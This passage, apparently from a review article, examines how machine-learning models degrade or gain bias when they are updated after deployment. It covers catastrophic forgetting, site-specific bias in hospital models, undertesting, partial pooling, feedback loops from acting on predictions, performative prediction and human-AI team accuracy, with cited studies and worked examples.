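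This is good evidence that remembering old configurations has practical value, but it does not show that continual learning would beat full retraining in a factory that could store all its data. A new configuration also adds a new kind of case without making the old labels wrong, which suits these methods best.

Results from one production line may not carry over to another. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in images of industrial products, found that performance depended on both the detector and the structure of the task sequence. Its tasks do not include changes in inspection hardware or quality standards, either of which could make old examples misleading.

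### WeightRec: edits that must work on later data

Besides forgetting older data, an updated model can over-fit to its latest training window. *WeightRec* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this over-fitting in systems that recommend a user's next item from a sequence of past choices. A language-model agent inspects the recommender's parameters and internal representations and proposes a direct edit. The edit is a small program that specifies which parameters to change and calculates their new values from statistics on user feedback.

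Before accepting an edit, the system tests it on interactions later than those used to construct it. An edit that fits a chance pattern in one week's data is therefore likely to fail if the pattern has disappeared by the next week. The system keeps accepted edits in a chain and can recalculate their values when new feedback arrives.

Huang and colleagues tested WeightRec on three datasets with three types of recommender. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of a list of ten. After three successive updates, WeightRec scored on average 25% higher, in relative terms, than incremental fine-tuning. Combining the two methods increased this gain to 28%.

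Testing on later data does not remove the risk. If the agent tries many useless edits, some will pass by chance, just as repeated drift tests produce false alarms. An edit that fits a fad would also pass if the fad lasted through both periods. Three updates are too few to show whether a long chain of edits remains reliable. *Weight Coding* (2026) reports gains from a related method on recommenders in live use, which suggests that the approach can work outside historical datasets.

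### When to retrain on everything

Full retraining is simpler than any of these methods, and its main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. Suppose an operator updates a model every month for five years and each month brings the same amount of data. Retraining from scratch each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 months of data per pass through the training sets. Replay that spends as many training steps on stored cases as on new data processes the equivalent of about 120. This difference matters for a large neural network but is negligible for a small model that trains in seconds.

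In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested full retraining on such a small model. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and retrained a logistic regression on all past data, on only the latest period, or on a random sample of all past data about the size of one period. They also tested a model without updates.

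Full retraining and training on the random sample produced the highest and most stable AUROC, with little difference between them. Training on the latest period gave less stable results and larger differences between groups of patients. Leaving the model unchanged was not always the worst choice. The random sample did better than the latest period despite containing about the same number of records. Its advantage may have come from covering a longer period, but it probably also included more patients and so more independent evidence.

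If a continual method would save only a few seconds of computing, full retraining is usually the better choice, provided the operator can legally keep the records and the old labels are still correct. The continual method adds settings and failure modes for little benefit. If storage is the problem, a random sample of past data may be enough.

After concept drift, full retraining has the same weakness as replay and can be worse. In the hypertension example, a model trained on nine years of records from before the new guideline and one year from after it would give a patient with a reading of 135 only a 10% probability of hypertension. The operator could discard the older records, but would lose everything in them that was still true. If the date of the change is known, it may be better to relabel the old cases under the new guideline, which is possible here because the records contain the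 blood pressure readings. When old cases can't be relabelled, adding an input that records which rule applied lets a sufficiently flexible model learn the new relation while still using the older records.

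## When a model adapts to one site or one group of users

The relation between inputs and correct answers can vary by place as well as over time. An operator serving several hospitals can train one model for all of them or let each hospital's copy learn from its own patients. Local training helps when patients, equipment or medical practice differ between hospitals. It can also produce local bias, in which a model learns a pattern specific to one site or group of users as if it were general.

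### Useful and doubtful local patterns

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared intensive-care models from a university hospital in Dresden with models from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all using the same 28 routine measurements. For models that predicted death, AUROC fell by between 0.06 and 0.12 when they were applied at the other hospital. For models that predicted a long stay, it fell by 0.15 to 0.20 when Boston models were applied in Dresden, but by less than 0.1 when Dresden models were applied in Boston.

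One difference was the recorded share of oxygen in the air patients breathed, which averaged 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston. This was probably because Dresden's staff entered 21%, the share in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. The Dresden models associated a low share with a lower risk of death, while the Boston models associated it with a higher risk. In Dresden, a low value often just meant that the patient could breathe without help, so it was a valid sign of lower risk there.

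Local training also produced a more doubtful pattern. Low levels of albumin, a blood protein, usually go with a higher risk of death. The Boston models learned this, but the Dresden models learned the opposite. Bohlen and colleagues suspect a confounding factor in the Dresden data, which could be something such as a treatment that raises albumin in the sickest patients. In that case, the pattern would disappear if doctors changed the treatment. As long as this pattern and the earlier one hold in Dresden's records, learning either will improve a model's score on other Dresden patients.

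### When doctors test some patients less

Undertesting can do more harm, because it makes the labels wrong. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the records miss more of that group's illness.

Suppose a hospital serves two districts, and 10% of the patients from each have a certain infection. Doctors test every infected patient from the first district but only half of those from the second. The records then show infection rates of 10% and 5%, and a model that uses patients' addresses will learn to halve its risk estimate for the second district. When the hospital tests the model on its own records, the 5% estimate looks correct, while a model that gave the true rate of 10% would seem to overestimate the risk twofold.

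The records would look the same if patients from the second district really were infected half as often. Measuring the model's accuracy at the same site therefore can't show whether the adaptation is useful or harmful, however many patients are included. The hospital could find out whether the infection rates really differ by testing a random sample of patients from both districts, whether or not a doctor had asked for the test.

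Under simplifying assumptions, Chang and colleagues proved that undertesting creates no gap between groups in how well a model ranks patients if the groups have the same inputs and the same risks. The same is true if only the inputs differ and doctors undertest the lower-risk group. Undertesting is therefore most worrying in a group that is at higher risk or whose illness shows itself differently. Even without a gap in ranking, the missed cases can make the model's risk estimates too low for everyone.

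Differences in testing between groups can be small and can go in either direction. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two American hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At Beth Israel Deaconess, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients, but troponin tests for 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients. The University of Michigan's hospital had similar differences. A model for serious infections trained on such records might underestimate the risk for Black patients, while a model for heart damage might underestimate it for White patients. The study did not examine why doctors ordered the tests, so it does not show which group's testing rate was closer to what its patients needed.

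### The case for local models

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that a model often needs to work only at the hospital that uses it. In their example, hospital A builds a model that predicts a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model works well there but fails when hospital B adopts it, because hospital B lacks hospital A's policy on antibiotics. The failure at hospital B is no reason for hospital A to stop using the model.

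They think people demand that a model work everywhere as a substitute for evidence that it is valid, and that this demand often leads to mediocre performance at many sites. They would instead require the model to keep working at hospital A over time, and would want the staff to understand why it works so that they know to update it if the antibiotic policy ends. General validity remains the right goal for research into a disease itself, such as finding markers that predict which COVID-19 patients will have a dangerous immune reaction.

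The argument is convincing for a policy the hospital knows about. It is weaker for habits nobody has noticed, because a model can pass tests at hospital A year after year while underestimating the risk of an undertested group. Futoma and colleagues ask whether a model is right for the right reasons, but a local accuracy score can't show this. They cite data in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because they received more intensive care.

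They also defend using information about local practice, which is often highly predictive. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cautions that part of a model's accuracy can come from signals that appear only after clinicians have recognized the illness. For example, a model that treats an urgent blood culture as a sign of sepsis may score well but mostly warn doctors about patients they already suspect have it.

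Local adaptation also isn't always necessary. In *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive, models trained at one hospital performed unevenly at three others. But once a model had been trained on data from all four, adding the patient's hospital as an input changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001. AUROC within a hospital would not show a benefit that came only from raising or lowering all of that hospital's risk estimates together. Some models also transfer well after training at a single site. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on NYU records lost little performance on records from another health system.

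### Copies that grow apart

If each hospital's copy of a model keeps learning, the copies will come to differ. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call differences between copies at the same moment synchronic variation, and change in a single copy over time diachronic evolution. They argue that discussions of medical AI have concentrated on change over time and neglected the differences between copies.

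Differences between local copies add to the work of oversight. If 200 hospitals each update their own copy every month, regulators have 2,400 versions a year to oversee, compared with 12 for a shared model. Hatherley and Sparrow add that having more copies makes a serious failure in at least one of them more likely. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure among the 200 would be 87%. But a failure of the shared model would affect all 200 hospitals at once.

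The main difficulty for the quality of care is that doctors have to judge how far to trust the output. A doctor who works at two hospitals may use two versions of the same product with different weaknesses, and either may have changed since last month. Doctors already deal with differences in equipment and procedure, but a model may change faster than they can learn its new behaviour.

Informed consent becomes harder to obtain when the model helps to deliver a treatment, as in robotic surgery. A patient who returns after a year, or who moves to another hospital, may face different risks from the same product, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what they are. Hatherley and Sparrow are less concerned about models that only advise the doctor, because doctors don't usually have to tell patients which tools they used in forming their advice.

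Hatherley and Sparrow's concern about equity applies mainly to differences between copies of a model. Local learning could serve minorities whom the original training data under-represented, but some copies may also stop improving while others get better, leaving some patients with an obsolete system. Federated learning can prevent this by having each hospital train on its own records and share only the resulting changes to the model, so that all of them use one common version. However, some hospitals can't afford the computing equipment and standard data formats this requires, and the common model may suit only the largest group of patients. Hatherley and Sparrow offer no measurements of how far copies diverge in practice, so their paper does not show how large these risks are.

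### How much weight local data deserve

Partial pooling is a compromise between a local model and a shared one. Each site's estimate is a weighted average of its own data and the data from all sites:

estimate = w · local average + (1 − w) · overall average

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Here n is the number of local cases, s² is the variance of single cases within a site, and t² is the variance of the true averages between sites. The local average has an expected squared error of s²/n because of chance. For the overall average it is t², because the site may differ from the rest. Weighting each average in inverse proportion to its expected squared error gives w.

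Suppose about 10% of patients have an infection, so s² is 0.09, and hospitals' true rates typically differ from the overall average by two percentage points, so t is 0.02. Then s²/t² is 0.09/0.0004 = 225. With 75 local cases, the weight is 75/300, or 25%. With 2,025 cases, it is 2,025/2,250, or 90%. If a hospital finds the infection in 16% of its patients, its estimate is 11.5% with 75 cases and 15.4% with 2,025.

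| Local cases | Weight of local data | Typical error, local data only (points) | Typical error, overall average only (points) | Typical error, partial pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 225 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2,025 | 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Partial pooling protects a small site from over-fitting to chance, but not from bias in its labels. If a hospital records only half of its infections, its data will show a rate of 5% instead of the true 10%. With 75 cases, partial pooling gives an estimate of 8.8%, but with 2,025 cases it gives 5.5%, so more local data makes the estimate worse. If the rate also drifts, only recent cases should count, and a small hospital may never have enough of them for its own data to get a high weight.

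More complex models need more local cases before training on local data alone works better than adding outside data. Bohlen and colleagues trained models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 patients from Boston. For predicting death, Dresden data alone worked better from about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for boosted decision trees. They appear to have combined the two sets of records without weighting them, so a model trained on 1,250 Dresden patients would have had about 45 Boston patients for each local one. Giving the Dresden patients more weight might have kept the Boston data useful at larger numbers of local patients.

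### The most active users

Local bias can also come from a small group of very active users. Suppose a news app has 1,000 users, of whom 50 open 100 articles a week each and the other 950 open two each. The 50 make up 5% of users but account for 5,000 of the 6,900 clicks, or 72%. If sport gets 80% of their clicks and 40% of everyone else's, it makes up 69% of the training data, although on average it makes up 42% of a user's clicks.

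A random sample of clicks would not expose the problem, because the same fifty people dominate the test data too. The operator can calculate accuracy for each user and average over users, or report results for heavy and light users separately. Limiting the number of examples per user during training has a similar effect. Hospital models that score patients every day have the same problem, since someone who stays for 60 days provides 30 times as many examples as someone who stays for two.

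A large site can dominate in the same way, and leaving it out of training shows how much the model depends on it. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) left out each of eight research centres in turn, one of which had 41% of the 1,945 subjects. On that centre's patients, the model's C-index, which measures how well it ranks patients by how soon an event will happen, was 0.904, the lowest of the eight but still close to the average of 0.938. The performance of a second part of the model, which predicted the course of the disease, varied much more, explaining between 3% and 62% of the variation in patients' starting levels, depending on the centre.

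### Results for subgroups and outside sites

An overall score can hide losses in the cases that matter most. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026) compared a model from one hospital with models trained at a second, testing all of them on the second hospital's images. The local models recognized three classes of image more often but missed more cases in two others, HG and SM2, which in standard notation are high-grade lesions and cancers that have grown deeper into the bowel wall. The local models' overall accuracy was 77%, but their average accuracy across classes was 47%.

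In Toronto, a model trained at community hospitals had done worse at academic ones, and Subasri and colleagues also broke down the change by age. AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 0.26, so AUROC alone would have been misleading for this group.

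Tests at outside sites can reveal over-fitting that local tests miss. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) simulated eight clinical sites where the same input had different effects from site to site. The more complex models scored higher in internal tests, but their scores fell more at sites left out of training, and the drop grew as the sites became less alike. Bohlen and colleagues found the same pattern between Dresden and Boston.

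However, a drop in performance at an outside hospital does not prove local bias, because outcomes for the patients there may be harder to predict. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) therefore measures how closely each outside patient resembles the development data. At one hospital, the error rose slowly as patients became less similar, then sharply in the least similar tenth. Local bias is a more likely explanation if a model also fails on patients who closely resemble those it was trained on.

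Success at an outside hospital is not conclusive either. In a study of six groups of surgical patients, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) found that the accuracy of risk estimates depended largely on how similar the training and test groups were. Two hospitals may also share a bias. The Boston and Michigan hospitals had nearly the same racial differences in medical testing, so a model trained on one hospital's labels could perform well on the other's despite having learned that bias.

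### Training at one hospital after another

A company that installs a model at one hospital and then retrains it at the next also risks catastrophic forgetting. In *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) simulated this using data from 104,322 intensive-care patients in four American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on each system in turn to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, four hours ahead.

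They compared plain fine-tuning with their own method, WUPERR, which combines replay with a penalty on changes to important parameters, as in EWC. To protect privacy, WUPERR freezes the network's first layer after training at hospital A and replays the numbers this layer computes from each patient's record, so the records themselves aren't passed on. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct after training at all four hospitals.

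| Hospital | Fine-tuning | WUPERR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| B | 22.3% | 25.3% |
| C | 28.3% | 30.3% |

Before the model was trained on data from the other hospitals, 37.3% of its alarms at hospital A were correct. Fine-tuning raised the number of false alarms per correct one from about 1.7 to 2.2, while WUPERR lowered it to about 1.5. The fine-tuned model also detected a smaller share of the sepsis cases at hospital A, so a shift in the alarm threshold alone is unlikely to explain the loss. WUPERR kept its advantage when Amrollahi and colleagues changed the order of the hospitals, but all four were large academic centres.

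The labels limit what this experiment can show. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a blood culture and started antibiotics, so patients with unsuspected infections counted as not having sepsis. Hospital D was Beth Israel Deaconess, where Black emergency patients were slightly less likely than matched White patients to have a blood culture taken. If intensive care had similar differences, replay would have preserved the resulting bias along with the useful knowledge.

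Later work has tried to keep site-specific knowledge in separate parts of a model. *CARL-CXR* (2026) leaves a large image network frozen and adds small trainable modules, with a router that chooses between them for each chest X-ray. After training on images from Boston and then from Stanford, its AUROC on the Boston images had fallen by only 0.012. The router correctly identified the source of 75% of the images. When both sources counted equally, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that knows where its X-rays come from could choose the module without the router.

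*Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) instead trained a shared model across four sites on a series of tasks. With plain federated training, AUROC on the first task fell by nearly 10 points out of 100. An EWC-style penalty reduced the drop to about 4 points, and adding replay of typical examples reduced it to about 2. The combined method improved most on plain training at the site with the most unusual patients, where AUROC was 84.5 instead of 78.6. But the test images came from CheXpert, which comes only from Stanford, so the four "sites" were probably subsets of one hospital's data and may have differed less than real hospitals do.

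## When people act on the model's predictions

The sepsis labels in the four-hospital experiment depended on what doctors had ordered. Once a hospital uses a model, those orders depend partly on its output, so its predictions influence the labels for its next update. Such feedback loops take at least three forms. In a prevention loop, people prevent the predicted event, so correct warnings look like false alarms. In a copying loop, people enter the model's answer in a record that later becomes a training label. In a search loop, people look for cases only where the model predicts them, so the other cases get no label. Chatbot users' ratings can create another loop when developers use them as a training reward.

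### Prevented events that look like false alarms

The more effective a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decay, as Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. A model on a hospital ward might flag 1,000 patients a year, of whom 400 would deteriorate without intervention. If the warnings help doctors save 10% of those 400, the records will show 360 correct warnings and 640 false ones, so the share of correct warnings will appear to fall from 40% to 36%. If they help doctors save half of the 400, the share will appear to fall to 20%.

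Outcome records alone are not enough to tell whether a model has become less accurate or people have prevented some of the outcomes it predicted. Davis and colleagues followed a Vanderbilt model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of a four-year evaluation, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to the number the model predicted. The researchers note that this could mean either that care had improved or that the model's probabilities had become less accurate.

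A model retrained on such records estimates a patient's risk given that doctors have seen the old model's warning, rather than the risk under ordinary care. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a score that already drives interventions can lead to inaccurate probabilities for this reason. Doctors who see the new, lower estimate may stop giving the care that had lowered the risk.

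### Answers copied into the record

Consider a model that finds pneumonia in 20% of chest X-rays when the true rate is 10%. Staff copy its answer in 90% of cases and judge correctly in the rest. The records then show

recorded rate = 0.9 × model's rate + 0.1 × true rate = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%

A model retrained on these records will find pneumonia in 19% of X-rays. Its error has shrunk from ten percentage points to nine. Each further retraining removes another 10% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about seven rounds, or seven years if the hospital retrains annually.

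Monitoring is affected just as badly. Comparing the original model's rate of 20% with the recorded 19% gives an error of one point, when the true error is ten points. The table shows how both problems depend on the share of answers that staff copy.

| Answers copied | Retrainings needed to halve the error | Share of the error visible in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 7 | 10% |
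| 99% | 69 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that each update uses only records collected while the latest version was in use. Adding records from before the model was introduced would speed up the correction, as long as the patients in them resemble current patients.

### Looking only where the model points

The best-known search loop comes from predictive policing. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a 2018 analysis by Ensign and colleagues of a system that assigns police according to the crimes discovered in each area. If the system counts only discovered crimes, it eventually sends all the police to the area with the most crime, even if the difference between areas is slight.

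In a simple example, a city starts by dividing its patrols equally between two districts, and crime is 10% more common in the first. In each later period, it divides them in proportion to the crimes that patrols found in each district the period before. The ratio of the first district's patrols to the second's grows by 10% each period, so after 24 periods the first district has 91% of the patrols. If crime were equally common in both districts, this rule would preserve any uneven initial split, because patrols would find crime in proportion to their numbers.

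A hospital that tests only the patients its model flags has a similar problem. Sick patients whom the model misses go untested and may be labelled healthy, like those whom doctors undertest. Unlike in the copying loop, reading the existing results more carefully would not help, because these patients have no test results.

### Where repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change the data they predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use a model with parameters θ. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on the data that the current model has produced:

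θ_(t+1) = G(θ_t) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same parameters, so that G(θ) = θ. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends mainly on how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call the distribution map ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the data by at most εd. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Two further numbers describe the loss. Its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data, and it curves upwards by at least γ. They prove that

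‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below γ/β, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point.

This theorem applies to the pneumonia example. For a model that estimates one rate by minimizing squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. Copying 90% of the model's answers makes ε equal to 0.9, which is why the error shrinks by a tenth with each retraining. If staff copied every answer, ε would be 1 and every model would be stable, however wrong, because the records would always match its predictions.

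Retraining may never settle if the model's predictions change the data too sharply. Suppose patients have a 40% risk of dying without a treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors give the treatment whenever the model predicts a risk of at least 30%. If the model predicts 40%, the doctors give the treatment, and the recorded death rate is 20%. After retraining, the model predicts 20%, the doctors withhold the treatment, and the death rate returns to 40%. The predictions alternate forever, and each is wrong while it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the retrained model switches between 0 and 1.

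Even if retraining settles on a stable model, another model may have a lower loss once people use it. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of biased coin whose chance of heads moves towards the prediction. In one example, the coins would come up heads 70% and 30% of the time if predictions had no effect. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and those are the rates that follow. But a model that predicts 83% and about 17% has a slightly lower squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. It is overconfident, since the actual rates become 77% and 23%, but it makes the results easier to predict.

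Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when the model's predictions have little effect on the data, but the guarantee weakens as that effect grows. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, even though ε is below γ/β.

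Also, the model with the lowest loss is not always the one users need. In the pneumonia example, if a model always predicted 0%, staff would copy its answer and record almost no pneumonia. Its squared error against the records would then be only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a model that correctly predicted 10%.

The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, but hospital records contain decisions made under every earlier version, and doctors' trust in a model changes with experience. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect which drift in a data stream comes from the model's own predictions.

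### When false alarms come true

Errors shrink in the pneumonia example because staff sometimes correct the model, but they can grow if the corrections never reach the records. Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The death is recorded accurately, but a model retrained on that record becomes more likely to predict death for similar patients. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient still dies, so the errors accumulate only toward predicting too many deaths.

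In one study, researchers trained models on the first two years of data and simulated updates over the next two decades. Without feedback, a random forest updated yearly did much better than a locked one. When every false alarm was recorded as a death, the locked model did better.

In one test, a logistic regression's false-positive rate on clean test data started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates, but its AUROC stayed stable and did not reveal the damage. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, while its alarm threshold moved too low. The team reset the threshold after each update to flag 20% of recorded survivors, but patients who had been falsely flagged earlier were no longer recorded as survivors. If each new model flagged all of those patients again and 20% of the other survivors, the true false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 36% and then 49%.

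The choice of training data made a large difference. Updating the model on only the latest batch raised the false-positive rate most, while keeping the original training data slowed the increase. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to the hospital's new records system. A short training window leaves out the only labels that the model has not influenced.

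In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues extended the simulations to data on income and credit risk. When the false-positive rate was high, larger neural networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the false labels more closely. On the hospital data, the alarm threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false-positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% gave better results in the long run. With a sliding training window, frequent updates did more harm than rare ones, but if the system kept all its data, update frequency made no significant difference.

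Most of these simulations assume that every false alarm comes true, which Adam and colleagues call a worst case. The process slows considerably when doctors overrule some alarms. In the 2022 simulations, correcting half the false alarms at random preserved more accuracy than using a stricter threshold that halved their number.

### When warnings succeed

A model can also degrade because its correct warnings lead people to prevent the events it predicts. The simulations by Vaid and colleagues, which first appeared in the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), used records of 130,000 patients from Boston and New York. They varied the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead staff to prevent the event.

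In the first scenario, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained it and repeated this for later periods. After each update they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. With an effective intervention rate of only 5%, the AUROC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without any intervention. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model does not flag, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Performance then roughly levelled off. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the loss of specificity in the published version as 9% to 39% after one retraining.

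Successful warnings may not explain all of this loss. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model considered safe, so they relabeled 1% of the patients it had correctly cleared as deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them, a 5% intervention rate saves four or five. With a specificity of 0.44, the model clears 396 of the 900 survivors, so neglect adds about four deaths. These added deaths are especially damaging because a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to lower its threshold to include patients who look healthy. Across all updates, average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a 5% intervention rate and to 0.41 at a 50% rate. If prevented deaths were the main cause, a tenfold increase in the intervention rate would probably have reduced specificity more.

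In the second scenario, one model contaminates the data for another. A hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then develops one that predicts death. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Preventing some of those injuries also prevented from 18 deaths at an intervention rate of 5% to 185 at 50%. The mortality model's AUROC fell by at most 0.03, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.54.

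In the third scenario, the hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one prediction makes the other out of date. When staff acted on 10% of the correct warnings, about 1% of the 23,053 predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, the share was 25% for kidney injury and 30% for death. In the simulation, any change in care invalidates the other prediction, so these figures probably overstate the problem. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating all of a patient's predictions after each change in treatment.

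Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed doctors and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, the Toronto warning system. Doctors had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The team then simulated retraining at a range of effective intervention rates informed by these observations, and a rate of 10% came closest to what they had seen on the ward. Each simulated retraining lowered CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

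This loss is much smaller than the one Vaid and colleagues found, although the intervention rate was twice as high. The two studies differ in their patients, models and assumptions about neglect, so the loss from retraining has to be estimated separately for each system. A hospital could reasonably accept a loss of this size if it expects larger gains from newer data, but not if it retrains every few months out of habit.

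### What the remedies cost

The most basic remedy is to record each prediction, who saw it and what they did next. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking affected patients. Without such records, data from every flagged patient may be unsuitable for later training. But tracking adds work, and Vaid and colleagues say that hospitals would have to stop using a model until they had a suitable way to deliver its predictions.

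Even when developers know which patients a prediction affected, they still need a way to handle those patients' labels. They can add an input that records whether staff acted on the model's advice, but models in the simulations over-fitted to it. They can also leave those patients out of the training data. Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. However, this also removes most new examples of high-risk patients, so the model can learn little about how their illnesses are changing.

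Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that drops flagged patients only if they did not deteriorate, and report that it may help. In the earlier ward example, this rule would remove 640 patients to exclude the 40 whom doctors had saved, leaving 360 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated. A model trained on the remaining data could still rank patients well, but it would greatly overestimate the risk for patients like those 360.

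Independent labels can break a copying loop. Feng and colleagues describe how a model for delirium in intensive care was updated using assessments by people who could not see its predictions. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion before and after they see a prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, because asking about every patient would disrupt the doctors' work.

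Even a few independent labels can be informative. In the pneumonia example, the model's rate is ten points too high. With 36 blind readings of randomly chosen X-rays, this gap would be twice its standard error. The ordinary records show a gap of only one point, and detecting it would take about 6,200 records. In a search loop, the hospital also has to test some patients whom the model did not flag. Blind readings do not solve a prevention loop, because a death that doctors prevented does not appear in the chart.

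The most direct solution to a prevention loop is to withhold the predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients. The model still scores them, but nobody sees the result, so their outcomes show what happens without a warning. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically but say its ethics need examination. On the example ward, if warnings were withheld for 10% of patients, staff would get no warning about roughly 100 patients a year whom the model had flagged. About 40 of them would deteriorate, including four whose deterioration a warning would have prevented.

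The hospital could then estimate the true share of correct warnings with a standard error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 40% to 25%, but not to distinguish 40% from the 36% in the ordinary records. A larger group would give a more precise estimate but harm more patients. The comparison may also be imperfect, because doctors who have worked with the model may have learned to recognize the same warning signs.

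Statistical adjustment avoids withholding help by using data on who received which treatment to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It requires strong assumptions, such as that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Feng and colleagues add that for continuous monitoring, these assumptions must hold at every point in time.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring for feedback loops among the recommendations that published governance frameworks share. The EU's AI Act also addresses such loops. But many hospitals have yet to do much simpler checks. The paper reports that although most US hospitals use predictive models, only two-thirds assess them for accuracy and half for bias.

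### When a better model makes a worse team

Users also learn from a model's behaviour, and an update can make what they have learned wrong. Suppose a model is right for 98% of 500 younger patients and 70% of 500 older ones. The doctors who use it are right 90% of the time on their own, and they have learned to accept its answers for younger patients and judge older patients' cases themselves. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 98% for older patients but lowers it to 80% for younger ones.

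| Situation | Model's accuracy | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84% | 94% |
| New model, doctors keep their old habits | 89% | 85% |
| New model, doctors have adjusted | 89% | 94% |

The model has improved by five points, but the team's accuracy drops by nine until the doctors learn where the new errors are. If another update comes before then, their knowledge of the model's errors may never be up to date.

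Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiments, people repeatedly decided whether to accept a simulated system's advice, saw the results, and learned when the system tended to be wrong. An update that made the system more accurate could still lower the team's performance if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the system. In a companion paper that year, they found that people work better with a system whose errors follow a simple, consistent pattern.

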